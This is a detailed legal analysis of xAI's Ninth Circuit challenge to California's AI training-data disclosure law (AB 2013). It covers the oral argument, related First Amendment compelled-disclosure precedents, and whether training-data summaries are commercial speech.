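The argument lasted about 46 minutes. The Ninth Circuit usually allots each side 10 to 20 minutes, so the hearing ran slightly longer than the usual maximum. Reports differ on whether the judges sat in San Francisco or Pasadena.

In the trial court, xAI's lawyers came from Clement & Murphy, a firm that specializes in appeals, and Davis Wright Tremaine, which is known for media and free-speech work. The attorney general's office defends the law.

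Rawlinson has been on the court since President Clinton appointed her in 2000. President Trump appointed Forrest, a former Oregon state judge, in 2019. The third judge was named Smith, but it is not clear whether this was Milan D. Smith Jr. or N. Randy Smith, both of whom George W. Bush appointed.

Which Judge Smith sat on the panel could matter a good deal. Milan Smith wrote the 2024 opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the court sided with Musk's social media company against another California disclosure law. If he was on this panel, at least one judge had recently considered when such laws go too far and had ruled against the state. N. Randy Smith took no part in that case.

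The judges' politics are probably a poor guide. Appointees of Bush, Trump and Biden decided *X Corp.* unanimously.

### Rawlinson: is the request reasonable?

Rawlinson asked whether it is reasonable for the government to want citizens to know what goes into AI models. xAI could say yes without giving up its case, because it argues for strict scrutiny, which requires much more than a reasonable aim.

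The word "reasonable" fits much better with Zauderer review, which asks whether the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest. To apply Zauderer, a judge must first decide that the summaries are commercial speech and then decline to use the Central Hudson test that Judge Bernal used. LawAI points out that the same disclosure requirement can be much more or less likely to survive depending on how a judge decides those two questions. Rawlinson's question makes most sense if she has decided both in California's favor, at least for the sake of argument.

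Her remark that xAI must show the request is unreasonable is harder to place, because it matches rational-basis review rather than any of the three First Amendment tests. Courts apply this very forgiving test to ordinary economic regulation, such as licensing rules for opticians. Under it, the challenger has to rule out every conceivable justification for the law.

| Test | What the state needs | Who must prove it at trial |
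| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | California |
| Central Hudson | A substantial interest, directly advanced, and a reasonable fit | California |
| Zauderer | A substantial interest and a reasonably related, factual disclosure without undue burden | California |
| Rational basis | Any conceivable legitimate reason | xAI must disprove it |

Rawlinson probably did not mean to apply rational-basis review to a law that makes companies publish information. A few other explanations are more likely.

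She may have been thinking of xAI's burden to show that it deserves an injunction. But under *O Centro* and *Thalheimer*, that burden doesn't mean xAI must prove the law unreasonable.

Or she may have been thinking of the burden of compliance. Only xAI knows what it would cost to catalogue its datasets, so it seems fair to expect the company to explain why providing a summary would be too burdensome. The Knight Institute argued similarly in its brief for California that xAI had not shown a First Amendment violation and that the law did not appear to burden the company's speech unduly.

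Habit could also explain it. According to LawAI, courts until fairly recently treated factual disclosures by businesses as commercial speech and usually gave them Zauderer review, and the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA* did much to unsettle that practice. Rawlinson had been an appeals judge for 18 years by 2018, and for most of that time, whether a required disclosure was reasonable was more or less the right question for a judge to ask.

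Judges often put the other side's case to a lawyer to see how the lawyer answers it, and the question about reasonableness could easily have been asked for that purpose. The remark about the burden of proof sounds more like a view of the law, though it was only one remark in a 46-minute argument and not a holding.

Rawlinson's use of the word "citizens" in her question might even help xAI. California's brief refers instead to consumers deciding which AI model to use. Bernal classified the summaries as commercial speech because they inform people about a transaction, and informing citizens in general, including people who will never use Grok, has less to do with any transaction. The Knight Institute's brief says that transparency helps people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". That is a sensible argument for transparency, but the part about citizens is awkward for a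 state that wants the summaries treated as commercial speech. Rawlinson probably did not intend to raise this issue.

### Forrest: where does the power end?

Forrest asked California's lawyer about the limits of the state's power to demand information, according to Popular AI's account of Reuters's coverage. Lawyers call this asking for a limiting principle. If the state may require one disclosure because some customers would find it useful, it seems the state may require almost anything. Some customers would like to know how much electricity Grok uses, which universities its engineers attended, or how often Musk asks for changes to it. A court that upholds AB 2013 needs to explain why its reasoning doesn't cover all of these.

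The point Forrest put to the state was very close to one of xAI's main objections. In its March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI complained that the Ninth Circuit's approach to commercial speech had "no limiting principle".

The question of where California's power ends matters most under a lenient test. Strict scrutiny already limits the state, because it requires a compelling interest each time and few laws survive it. A judge who asks for a limit is therefore at least considering a more lenient test, though she could be considering it in order to reject it. If California can't offer a limit, that is a reason to apply a stricter test to everyone.

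She might also want to rule for the state and be looking for a way to write the opinion. Judges inclined to uphold a law often ask its defender for a rule that wouldn't also justify too many other laws, so her questioning is consistent with either motive.

California could propose to the court limits on what a state may require companies to disclose. The facts would have to be about a product on offer, bear on choices buyers really make, and not be too burdensome to publish. These limits would fairly clearly exclude where the engineers went to university. Electricity use is less clear, because a business customer with emissions targets may well consider it when choosing between models.

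Forrest's question is harder for California because AB 2013 is open-ended, with its twelve topics serving only as a minimum. Even if the panel finds a satisfactory constitutional limit on the disclosures California may require, xAI can still argue that the law is too vague because it sets no clear limit of its own.

The parties went into the hearing still disagreeing about the basic facts of the trade secrets claim. California maintained that xAI had named no specific secret at risk. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its September reply brief that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to work out which data to gather. xAI needs to persuade two judges on only one of its three claims, but neither Rawlinson's question nor Forrest's helps it much on the trade secrets claim.

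### A cold reception, or hard questions for everybody?

Press accounts of the hearing point in two directions. In one, xAI met a cold reception. In the other, the panel pressed both sides.

The first reading relies heavily on Rawlinson. It seems to describe her accurately but goes too far as a description of the panel, since she has only one of three votes. The second reading also takes account of Forrest and is probably better.

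Hard questions for both sides are still slightly better news for California than for xAI, because the state won in the trial court and keeps that win unless two judges vote to overturn it. Federal appeals courts reverse in only about one appeal in ten. That figure includes many hopeless cases that never get an oral argument, and the rate for serious constitutional disputes is certainly higher, but xAI would have been less likely to win even if the judges had asked no questions.

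A judge with doubts about both sides could also vote to send the motion back to Bernal with instructions to apply the correct burden of proof. If the court did so, xAI would win its appeal, but AB 2013 would stay in force while Bernal reconsidered the motion.

### How well do questions predict rulings?

The best-known evidence comes from *Oral Advocacy and the Re-emergence of a Supreme Court Bar* (2005), which John Roberts published the year he became Chief Justice. He counted the questions the justices asked each side in 28 Supreme Court cases, 14 from the term that began in 1980 and 14 from the term that began in 2003. The side that got more questions lost 24 of the 28 cases, or 86%. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner later found the same tendency in a much larger set of cases covering roughly three decades.

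So there is something in the idea that judges give themselves away. It helps less than one might hope here, for a few reasons:

- Twenty-eight cases is a small sample. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 96%. The Supreme Court reverses in about two-thirds of the cases it hears, so someone who always bet on reversal would do about as well as the bottom of that range.
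- Roberts counted all the questions. Two exchanges that reporters found quotable say little about the totals, and reporters have every reason to pick the sharpest ones.
- Nine justices produce more questions than three circuit judges do. On a small panel, one talkative judge can dominate the count and then end up in dissent.

Recent Ninth Circuit arguments over California disclosure laws give a closer comparison, though only a handful of cases.

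In July 2024 a single panel heard *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the company later won, and *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a challenge to a law on children's privacy and safety online. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a report by a privacy group, described the judges in the NetChoice argument as unconvinced that the trial court had used the right standard for striking down a whole statute. A month later the panel threw out most of the injunction against the law for that reason. But it kept the part that stopped California from requiring companies to report on how their products might harm children, so the state lost on the provision that most resembled a disclosure law.

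The other comparison is a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and others to two California climate disclosure laws, one on greenhouse gas emissions and one on financial risks from climate change. A different panel heard it on 9 January 2026. *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, reported that the judges focused on whether the laws compel speech and whether that speech is commercial. Those were the central issues, but no one could have predicted the winner from that.

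The court's earlier order was a better guide to its climate-disclosure ruling than the January argument. In November 2025, the court blocked the financial-risk law during the appeal but let the emissions law proceed, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). The ruling came on 9 November 2026, nine days before the xAI hearing. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court kept the financial-risk law on hold and allowed California to require reports on emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy. The only change from the earlier order was that the court also blocked required reports on other indirect emissions.

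xAI has no such order in its favor, as AB 2013 has remained in force throughout. Together with the ordinary odds against anyone who appeals, this is a better reason to expect California to win than anything Rawlinson said. Forrest's question is a reason not to be very confident about it, and so is the possibility that the third judge was Milan Smith.

### When a decision might come

Ninth Circuit judges normally meet in private soon after an argument and take a tentative vote, so the panel may already have reached a provisional decision. After the vote, one judge drafts an opinion, and the others can change their minds until the court issues it.

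The court has no deadline for ruling. It tells litigants to expect most decisions three months to a year after argument. In recent disclosure cases, the NetChoice ruling took a month, *X Corp.* took seven weeks, and the climate ruling took ten months. Popular AI found no published decision in the xAI case when it checked on 28 November, ten days after the hearing.

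## How has the Ninth Circuit treated other disclosure laws?

The Ninth Circuit has usually let governments require companies to disclose facts about what they sell, but has blocked laws that make companies give opinions on contested subjects. In its November 2026 climate ruling, it also blocked a requirement to report facts, because those facts were mostly about other businesses' conduct.

These decisions limit what the xAI panel can do, since only the Supreme Court or a larger "en banc" panel, normally eleven Ninth Circuit judges, can overrule them. The most important one for the xAI case is Judge Lucy Koh's 2025 opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case. Judge Bernal followed it when he treated training-data summaries as commercial speech.

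### Phone radiation notices

In 2015 the city of Berkeley, California, ordered shops that sell mobile phones to give customers a short notice stating that the federal government limits exposure to radio-frequency radiation from phones, that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might exceed those limits, and that the manual explained safe use. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued, arguing that the city was making shops frighten people about a safe product.

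The Ninth Circuit refused to block Berkeley's ordinance in 2017. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *NIFLA v. Becerra*. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and again refused to block the ordinance, by two votes to one.

The *CTIA* majority settled two points that still bind later panels. It held that *Zauderer* review covers disclosures that protect health and safety as well as those that correct a deception. It also held that a factual statement doesn't become controversial merely because somebody can connect it to a controversial issue. Companies have argued that any disclosure touching a public controversy deserves stricter review since *NIFLA*, in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice about state services that included abortion. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part in *CTIA*, thought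 the phone notice was misleading as a whole because readers would conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous.

The ordinance did not last, because a trial judge held in 2020 that it conflicted with federal regulation of phones, a ground unrelated to the First Amendment.

Commercial disclosure requirements can still fail, as they did in two other cases about product warnings. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), an en banc panel blocked a city rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of the space in advertisements for sugary drinks, because the evidence suggested that warnings half the size would work. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the court stopped California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate, a common weedkiller. One international agency had called it a probable carcinogen, but the US Environmental Protection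 Agency and other regulators disagreed. The warning was therefore not "purely factual and uncontroversial", and it also failed the Central Hudson test.

### Content moderation and harm to children

Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinions in both of the disclosure cases that California lost in 2024.

The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they moderate content, and he would publish the reports. Each company had to say whether and how it defined certain categories, including hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to describe its policies on each category and give statistics, such as the number of posts it had flagged.

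California had a decent argument that the required reports were factual. The state imposed no definition of hate speech, and a company without one could answer "not applicable". But the court thought that a company filling in the reports would be "implicitly opining on whether and how certain controversial categories" of content should be moderated. It accepted that a platform's terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought the reports were not, because they would reveal the company's opinions about those terms and its reasons for them. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the requirement probably failed it. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

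The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* covered online services that children are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to write a report identifying any risk of "material detriment to children" from its handling of data, and a timed plan for reducing that risk. The attorney general could request the reports but had to keep them confidential.

California argued that the First Amendment did not apply to confidential reports of this kind. The court disagreed, again applied strict scrutiny, and blocked the requirement. Deciding what might harm a child is a matter of opinion, often about other people's speech, and the court thought the state was in effect using businesses as censors.

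### Oregon's drug-price reports

A year later, the judges in *Stolfi* reached the opposite result, holding that Oregon's law satisfies the First Amendment. Of the main rulings here, only *Stolfi* came after the preliminary-injunction stage, so the judges decided the First Amendment question rather than predicting its likely answer.

Oregon passed the law in 2018. It covers prescription drugs that cost $100 or more for a month's supply and whose price has risen by at least 10% in a year. Manufacturers must report each drug's price history, revenue, profit, production and marketing costs, and the ten highest prices paid for it in other countries. They must also report the "factors that contributed to the price increase". A state agency posts the reports on its website but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

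PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade association, sued in 2019 and won in the trial court. Judge Michael Mosman agreed with Oregon that the reports were commercial speech. He declined to apply Zauderer because the law made manufacturers justify themselves on a controversial subject, and he found that the law failed the Central Hudson test. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision by two votes to one.

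#### How can a forced report be commercial speech?

Oregon's reports fit the *Bolger* factors about as poorly as training-data summaries do. The reports aren't advertisements, and companies file them to comply with the law, not to make money.

Koh accepted this but answered that courts developed the usual tests for speech that companies choose to make, mostly advertising, and that applying them strictly to mandatory reports produces absurd results. If Oregon had made manufacturers announce their price increases in television commercials, those announcements would probably count as commercial speech and get lenient review. It would be strange to review the law more strictly because Oregon chose the milder option of collecting the same facts in an annual report.

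Koh considered two ways around the problem. The first, which she plainly preferred, was to treat reports to the government as a separate category. Companies and charities file thousands of such reports, including tax forms and disclosures to securities regulators, and nobody expects each one to survive strict scrutiny. Strict scrutiny would apply only if the government demanded a political or ideological statement. Koh did not adopt this approach, because *X Corp.* might not allow it and Oregon won either way. It would do little for AB 2013, because developers publish their summaries themselves instead of filing them with the government.

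(Elsewhere in the opinion, Koh described Zauderer as "akin to rational basis review". That may be where Judge Rawlinson's remark about xAI's burden of proof came from.)

She also argued that the reports were commercial speech under the court's existing cases. The Ninth Circuit had already applied that label to statements that proposed no sale, such as the Berkeley phone notice and the contact details for tenants' rights groups that San Francisco landlords must give tenants before offering to buy them out. In both cases, the information went to people who were making a deal or might make one. The company's preference for staying quiet didn't matter, since courts also treat health warnings on cigarettes as commercial speech, even though cigarette makers wouldn't volunteer them.

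Oregon's reports fit this pattern because they contain economic facts about particular drugs on the market, and buyers can use those facts. Koh distinguished *X Corp.* by asking whether the information means anything outside the transaction. People argue about what counts as hate speech without reference to any company's terms of service, but hardly anyone has views on a manufacturer's distribution costs apart from the drug it sells.

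The hardest disclosure for Oregon to defend was the "factors" behind a price increase. State regulations required companies to explain in narrative form all the major factors, financial and nonfinancial. Koh treated this as a question of historical fact about what the company had considered when it set the price. She also relied on an assurance from Oregon's lawyer that an answer as short as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. California has given xAI no comparable assurance about how short a training-data summary can be.

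#### Why did "information asymmetries" count?

The court didn't choose between the Zauderer and Central Hudson tests because it thought Oregon's law passed Central Hudson, the stricter one. That test first required the state to have a substantial interest, and consumer curiosity would not be enough.

Oregon's interest was in reducing information asymmetries, where one side of a deal knows much more than the other. A manufacturer knows what a drug costs to make and how much profit it earns, and a buyer who doesn't is in a weak position to ask for a discount. The Supreme Court had already recognized in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996) that states may regulate commercial speech to preserve a fair bargaining process.

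Oregon's legislature had written into the act that it was meant to let public and private purchasers negotiate discounts, which helped the state's case. The state was also a very large customer. Its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on prescription drugs for people in Medicaid and the children's health program. The court could therefore identify particular buyers, the disadvantage they faced and how they could use the information.

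The next requirement was that the law directly advance the interest. Mosman had found no evidence that the reports would lower drug prices. Koh replied that Oregon had never claimed they would. Its goal was to inform buyers and give them leverage, and she thought it was common sense that publishing prices and costs would do both. A footnote mentions evidence from Vermont, where the number of drugs with price increases large enough to trigger reporting fell by 79% in the four years after a similar law passed. But that is only a correlation, and the court did not base its decision on it.

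This is the most vulnerable part of the opinion, because almost any disclosure law will advance a state's goal of informing people. The only real safeguard is the earlier step, where the state has to explain why the lack of information matters. Oregon had a good explanation, but a court that accepted a vaguer one would greatly weaken the Central Hudson test.

On the last requirement, that the law be no more extensive than necessary, PhRMA helped the state by never proposing a shorter list of disclosures. It complained instead that the law left out other businesses in the supply chain. Koh also counted it in Oregon's favor that the state published the information itself, which the Supreme Court had suggested in *Riley* as a less burdensome alternative. AB 2013 does not have the state publish the information.

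#### The dissent

Judge Carlos Bea agreed that Oregon could probably require price histories, revenue and similar facts. He objected to the parts of the law that he thought exposed a company's pricing strategy, including its costs, profits and reasons for raising a price. He wrote that a person buying a Ford pickup expects the dealer to state the price, but not to hand over management's tariff forecasts or its estimates of what competitors will charge.

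Bea's best argument was that Koh's opinion was inconsistent with *X Corp.* The social media law also required only facts about what companies were already doing. Its reports would not have existed without a commercial service, and users might have consulted them when choosing a platform. Bea argued that California should have won that case under Koh's test. He also doubted that drug prices are less political than hate speech. In a Gallup poll before the 2024 election, 47% of respondents ranked reducing drug costs as the most important issue for their vote or among the most important.

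He is right that a simple distinction between fact and opinion doesn't explain both results. The subject matter explains them better. A platform that tells the public what it regards as racism is taking a position in a moral argument, whether it wants to or not, while a manufacturer that lists its research costs is mostly reporting accounting figures. That distinction is sensible, but judges will disagree about how to classify particular subjects. The narrative about price increases was a close case. While the appeal was pending, Oregon changed its regulation to make that narrative voluntary, although the statute still required reporting of the "factors".

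Bea also complained that the majority's reasoning had no clear limit. Koh replied that the limit was the close connection between the required speech and the sale of a drug. Judge Forrest later had a similar worry about California's argument at the xAI hearing.

### What happened to the Supreme Court petition?

On 23 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Oregon case, and PhRMA petitioned the Supreme Court on 20 February 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). The case name changed because O'Day now runs the Oregon agency. Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that PhRMA argued the Ninth Circuit had chosen the wrong standard for compelled speech and then misapplied it. xAI filed its supporting brief in March.

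The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case, and SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists the petition as pending. On 22 June the justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Court, whether they should take it, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. The Solicitor General has no deadline for answering, though replies to requests made in June often arrive around December.

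The request is good news for PhRMA, but perhaps not as good as its supporters think. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, writes that the Court makes only about a dozen such requests a term and eventually takes "roughly 70-75%" of the cases. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which wants the Court to reverse. That percentage looks too high, since a 2009 study by David Thompson and Melanie Wachtell found that the Court took about a third of the cases. The 75% figure is closer to how often the justices follow the government's advice, so Morgan's source may have confused the two numbers. Even a one-third chance is far better than the roughly 1% chance of an ordinary petition.

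If the Court takes the case, it will consider whether a reporting requirement receives and survives intermediate scrutiny whenever it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a particular product. That question directly covers only reports to a government, not summaries that companies post themselves, but the justices would almost certainly have to discuss how far commercial speech extends to answer it. The xAI panel could wait for the Court's decision but doesn't have to, and *Stolfi* remains binding for now.

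### The climate ruling of November 2026

The newest precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the ruling on California's two climate disclosure laws. The emissions law, SB 253, applies to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, and the financial-risk law, SB 261, to those with more than $500 million. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

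Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The ruling has three parts, because SB 253 divides emissions into "scopes":

- Scope 1 means emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks.
- Scope 2 means emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys and uses.
- Scope 3 means all its other indirect emissions. For a carmaker, these would include emissions from making the steel it buys and from customers driving its cars.

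The majority held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about the company's own operations and help investors decide where to put their money. Emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", the court wrote, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The ruling extends the category of commercial speech somewhat further than *Stolfi* did. Koh had stressed facts about a particular product on sale, while these reports describe a whole company and may interest its investors more than its customers.

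As in *Stolfi*, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* would have been enough. They accepted that California had substantial interests in reducing emissions and information asymmetries for investors. The state had better evidence than Oregon did, because it could cite studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

But the court rejected another of California's stated interests, stopping companies from misleading consumers about how green they were. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges did so because the record didn't show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. So even under intermediate scrutiny, a state can't count on judges to accept common sense in place of missing evidence.

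California's losses began with Scope 3. The majority held that these reports are not commercial speech, because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and have too little to do with the company's own operations and its dealings with investors. It held this even though the reports also consist of numbers and wouldn't require a company to endorse any view about climate policy. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed. Companies would have to collect figures from their suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden.

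The difference between Scope 2 and Scope 3 emissions is one of degree. Scope 2 emissions also usually come from somebody else's power station, but the company is more closely connected to them because it buys and uses the energy. The court's reasoning could make it harder to defend any law that requires a company to report on what others have done, perhaps including how other people created the data it trains on.

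SB 261 failed after the majority again applied strict scrutiny, this time for the more familiar reason that it considered the required disclosures subjective judgments on a politically contested subject. To describe its climate risks, a company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should affect its strategy.

The ruling also allows a direct comparison of the two tests, because the court considered the same argument under each. The business groups argued that California could publish its own estimates of emissions instead of making companies report them. WilmerHale reports that the court rejected this argument for Scopes 1 and 2, where it applied intermediate scrutiny. Morrison Foerster lists state estimates among the less burdensome alternatives that counted against the law for Scope 3, where the court applied strict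 scrutiny.

The trial court still has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is "severable", meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it isn't, California could lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports as well. The parties had until about 23 November to ask for a rehearing, but a published Ninth Circuit opinion binds later panels from the day the court files it, so this one already applied when xAI's lawyers argued on 18 November.

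### What pattern do the cases support?

| Case | Required disclosure | Who receives it | Test | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CTIA* (2019) | Notice about phone radiation limits | Customers | Zauderer | Allowed | Factual safety information about a product |
| *NetChoice* (2024) | Assessment of risks to children | State, confidentially | Strict scrutiny | Blocked | Opinions about harm |
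| *X Corp.* (2024) | Definitions and moderation of hate speech and other categories | State, which publishes it | Strict scrutiny | Blocked | Implied opinions on political subjects |
| *Stolfi* (2025) | Drug prices, costs and reasons for increases | State, which publishes most of it | Central Hudson | Upheld | Economic facts that help buyers bargain |
| *Sanchez* (2026), Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from own operations and purchased energy | State and public | Central Hudson | Allowed | Facts about the company that help investors |
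| *Sanchez*, Scope 3 | Other indirect emissions | State and public | Strict scrutiny | Blocked | Too much about third parties |
| *Sanchez*, SB 261 | Climate-related financial risks | Public, on the company's website | Strict scrutiny | Blocked | Predictions and value judgments |

In every row, the government won if the judges called the speech commercial and lost if they didn't. The sugary-drink and glyphosate cases show that a government can still lose when the speech is commercial, because a warning may be too large or its science too disputed.

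To get it, a state seems to need to ask for facts about the company's own products or operations that matter to somebody deciding whether to buy or invest. How controversial the general subject is seems to matter less, since the court allowed states to demand figures about drug prices and carbon emissions, which are both very controversial.

The Ninth Circuit hasn't decided any of these cases on the basis of who publishes the information. California lost over reports that went only to the state, and Berkeley won with a notice that shops handed to customers. But Berkeley's short notice isn't much like the document covering twelve topics that the training-data law requires. SB 261 is the closest match in format because it also makes companies write a report and post it on their own websites, and it failed because of what companies had to write.

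There is less evidence for this pattern than the seven rows suggest. Three rows come from a single opinion that is less than a month old, and another two come from the same three judges in the same summer. Bea's dissent and Bennett's partial dissent also show that judges on this court can disagree about how to apply the same precedents.

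## Are training-data summaries commercial speech, and which test follows?

Under current Ninth Circuit precedent, training-data summaries are probably commercial speech, and Zauderer review probably fits them better than the Central Hudson test that Judge Bernal chose. xAI disputes both points. Its argument about commercial speech is respectable, because California has trouble explaining the limits of a broad definition, but its argument about Zauderer conflicts with a precedent that binds the panel.

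### Can a silent company propose a transaction?

xAI set out its case for strict scrutiny most fully in its March brief to the Supreme Court in the Oregon drug-price case. In steps:

1. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. Companies have this right as well as people, and it covers plain facts as well as opinions.
2. A law that makes a company say something it would otherwise keep to itself dictates the content of its speech, so strict scrutiny applies unless there is an exception.
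3. The exception for commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a commercial transaction.
4. A company that says nothing about its training data proposes nothing.
5. AB 2013 therefore compels ordinary, fully protected speech, and California must satisfy strict scrutiny.

The first part of this argument is sound. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a Boston parade, the Supreme Court wrote that a speaker's right to choose what to say extends to "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid" and that businesses have this right too. Bernal also started from strict scrutiny. The argument's problems start with the definition of commercial speech.

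xAI told the justices that they had "defined" the category to cover only proposals, citing *United Foods* (2001), a dispute over compulsory payments for mushroom advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology found the same claim in xAI's Ninth Circuit brief and pointed out that the company had left out a word. The Supreme Court wrote "usually defined". In *Bolger*, the Court had already gone beyond the usual definition. A condom manufacturer wanted to mail informational pamphlets about venereal disease, and the Court held that these were commercial speech even though they did more than propose a sale.

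Still, California can't treat the usual definition of commercial speech as obsolete. In a passage of *X Corp.* that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, the Ninth Circuit called its exceptions to that definition "limited." The court refused to extend them to reports on content moderation.

As Judge Koh noted in *Stolfi*, companies often have to disclose facts they would rather keep quiet. If a company's preference for silence were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, most product labeling requirements would be at risk.

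xAI has an answer to this. It accepts that when a company is already advertising, or speaking to a customer at the point of sale, the government can sometimes make it add facts. A cereal box is an offer to sell cereal, so the sodium figure joins speech that the company has chosen to make. A training-data summary sits on a web page that no customer ever has to open.

But xAI already promotes Grok and sells subscriptions to it. It is silent only about the training data, much as a cereal company might prefer to be silent about sodium. AB 2013 applies only when a developer offers a system to the public, so a company that keeps its model to itself owes no summary. xAI's distinction therefore rests on the distance between the offer and the disclosure, which may be a click or two on the same website. That distance is a weak reason to apply the strictest test instead of the most lenient one.

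Facts about training data can be part of an ordinary sales pitch. Adobe has promoted its Firefly image generator as trained on licensed and public-domain images, because business customers worry about copyright claims. Hardly anyone would deny that this promotion is commercial speech. The example doesn't settle the case for California, because companies sometimes advertise their political values too, and a state could not force their rivals to announce theirs.

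xAI also argues that the right to stay silent deserves as much protection as the right to speak, and it quotes *Riley* on their "constitutional equivalence". The Court limited that remark to "the context of fully protected expression", and whether the summaries are fully protected is what the parties are fighting about. For commercial speech, the Court has reasoned differently. It protects advertising mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, and in *Zauderer* it described an advertiser's interest in withholding facts as "minimal".

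### Is training data like an ingredient?

In a brief quoted by MLex, California told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries contain facts that "will help consumers decide" which model to use. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls AB 2013 the equivalent of an ingredient label. It adds that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing, and says the company "cannot have it both ways".

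xAI can have it both ways to some extent. In its Supreme Court brief it compared its training data to Coca-Cola's secret formula, and Coca-Cola does print its ingredients. But federal rules let it write "natural flavors" without saying which ones. The comparison therefore supports a law that requires a general summary and counts against one that requires the recipe.

A less obvious weakness is that a model doesn't contain its training data in the way that a cake contains flour. Customers can also try the model, and xAI says performance is what most of them care about. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a good reply from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers, who warned that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination". This happens when a model has trained on a test's questions,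 so that its score overstates its ability. Someone who relies on published scores therefore has a reason to care about the training data. But a high-level summary would rarely reveal that a particular test was in the data, so this is a better argument for disclosure in general than for AB 2013.

The two sides also disagree about whether *Stolfi*, the Oregon case, covers public summaries. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI distinguishes Oregon's "government reporting requirement" from California's public "disclosure requirement." The group replies that Oregon publishes most of what it receives.

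xAI is right that the difference matters to whether strict scrutiny is the starting point, and Bernal agreed with it there. But it matters much less to whether the speech is commercial. Judge Koh supported that part of her opinion with two notices that businesses gave directly to the public, Berkeley's phone notice and San Francisco's notice to tenants. It would be odd if those notices could show that a report to the state was commercial speech but could not show the same about a notice to customers.

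xAI's other comparison is with *X Corp.*, where the required reports would have revealed a platform's opinions. It points to the two topics in AB 2013 that mention an "intended purpose": how the datasets serve the purpose of the system, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that there is no controversy about why developers clean data.

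That is usually true, since they mostly remove duplicates, spam and broken text. It is less obviously true of xAI. In June 2025 Musk wrote that the company would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", deleting errors, and then train on the result. What counts as an error is sometimes a political question, and a full explanation of the project would reveal some of xAI's opinions. But xAI could state in a high-level summary only that the purpose was to correct errors. Most of the other topics call for dates, quantities and yes-or-no facts, which do not resemble a definition of hate speech.

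### Where would the definition end?

xAI's broader complaint is that the Ninth Circuit's approach is circular. A court first asks whether the information would help people make decisions about a transaction. If so, the speech is commercial, and the state gets a more lenient test. To pass that test, the state says that it wants to help people make decisions about transactions. The usefulness of the information has then done all the work, and xAI says no disclosure law could ever fail.

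The company borrowed this objection from Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, who raised it in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a challenge to country-of-origin labels on meat. He warned that if informing consumers were always a sufficient interest, there would be "no end" to what states could make manufacturers disclose. Kavanaugh still voted to uphold the labels, but he relied on the government's long-standing interest in supporting American producers, which was more specific than an interest in informing consumers.

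The objection is weaker against using usefulness to classify speech as commercial than against using it to justify the disclosure requirement. Many facts about products would be commercial if a company put them in an advertisement, so calling them commercial is not alarming. But usefulness alone might then satisfy the state's burden. The Ninth Circuit's rule against mere "consumer curiosity" is supposed to prevent that, and how well it works depends on how seriously judges apply it.

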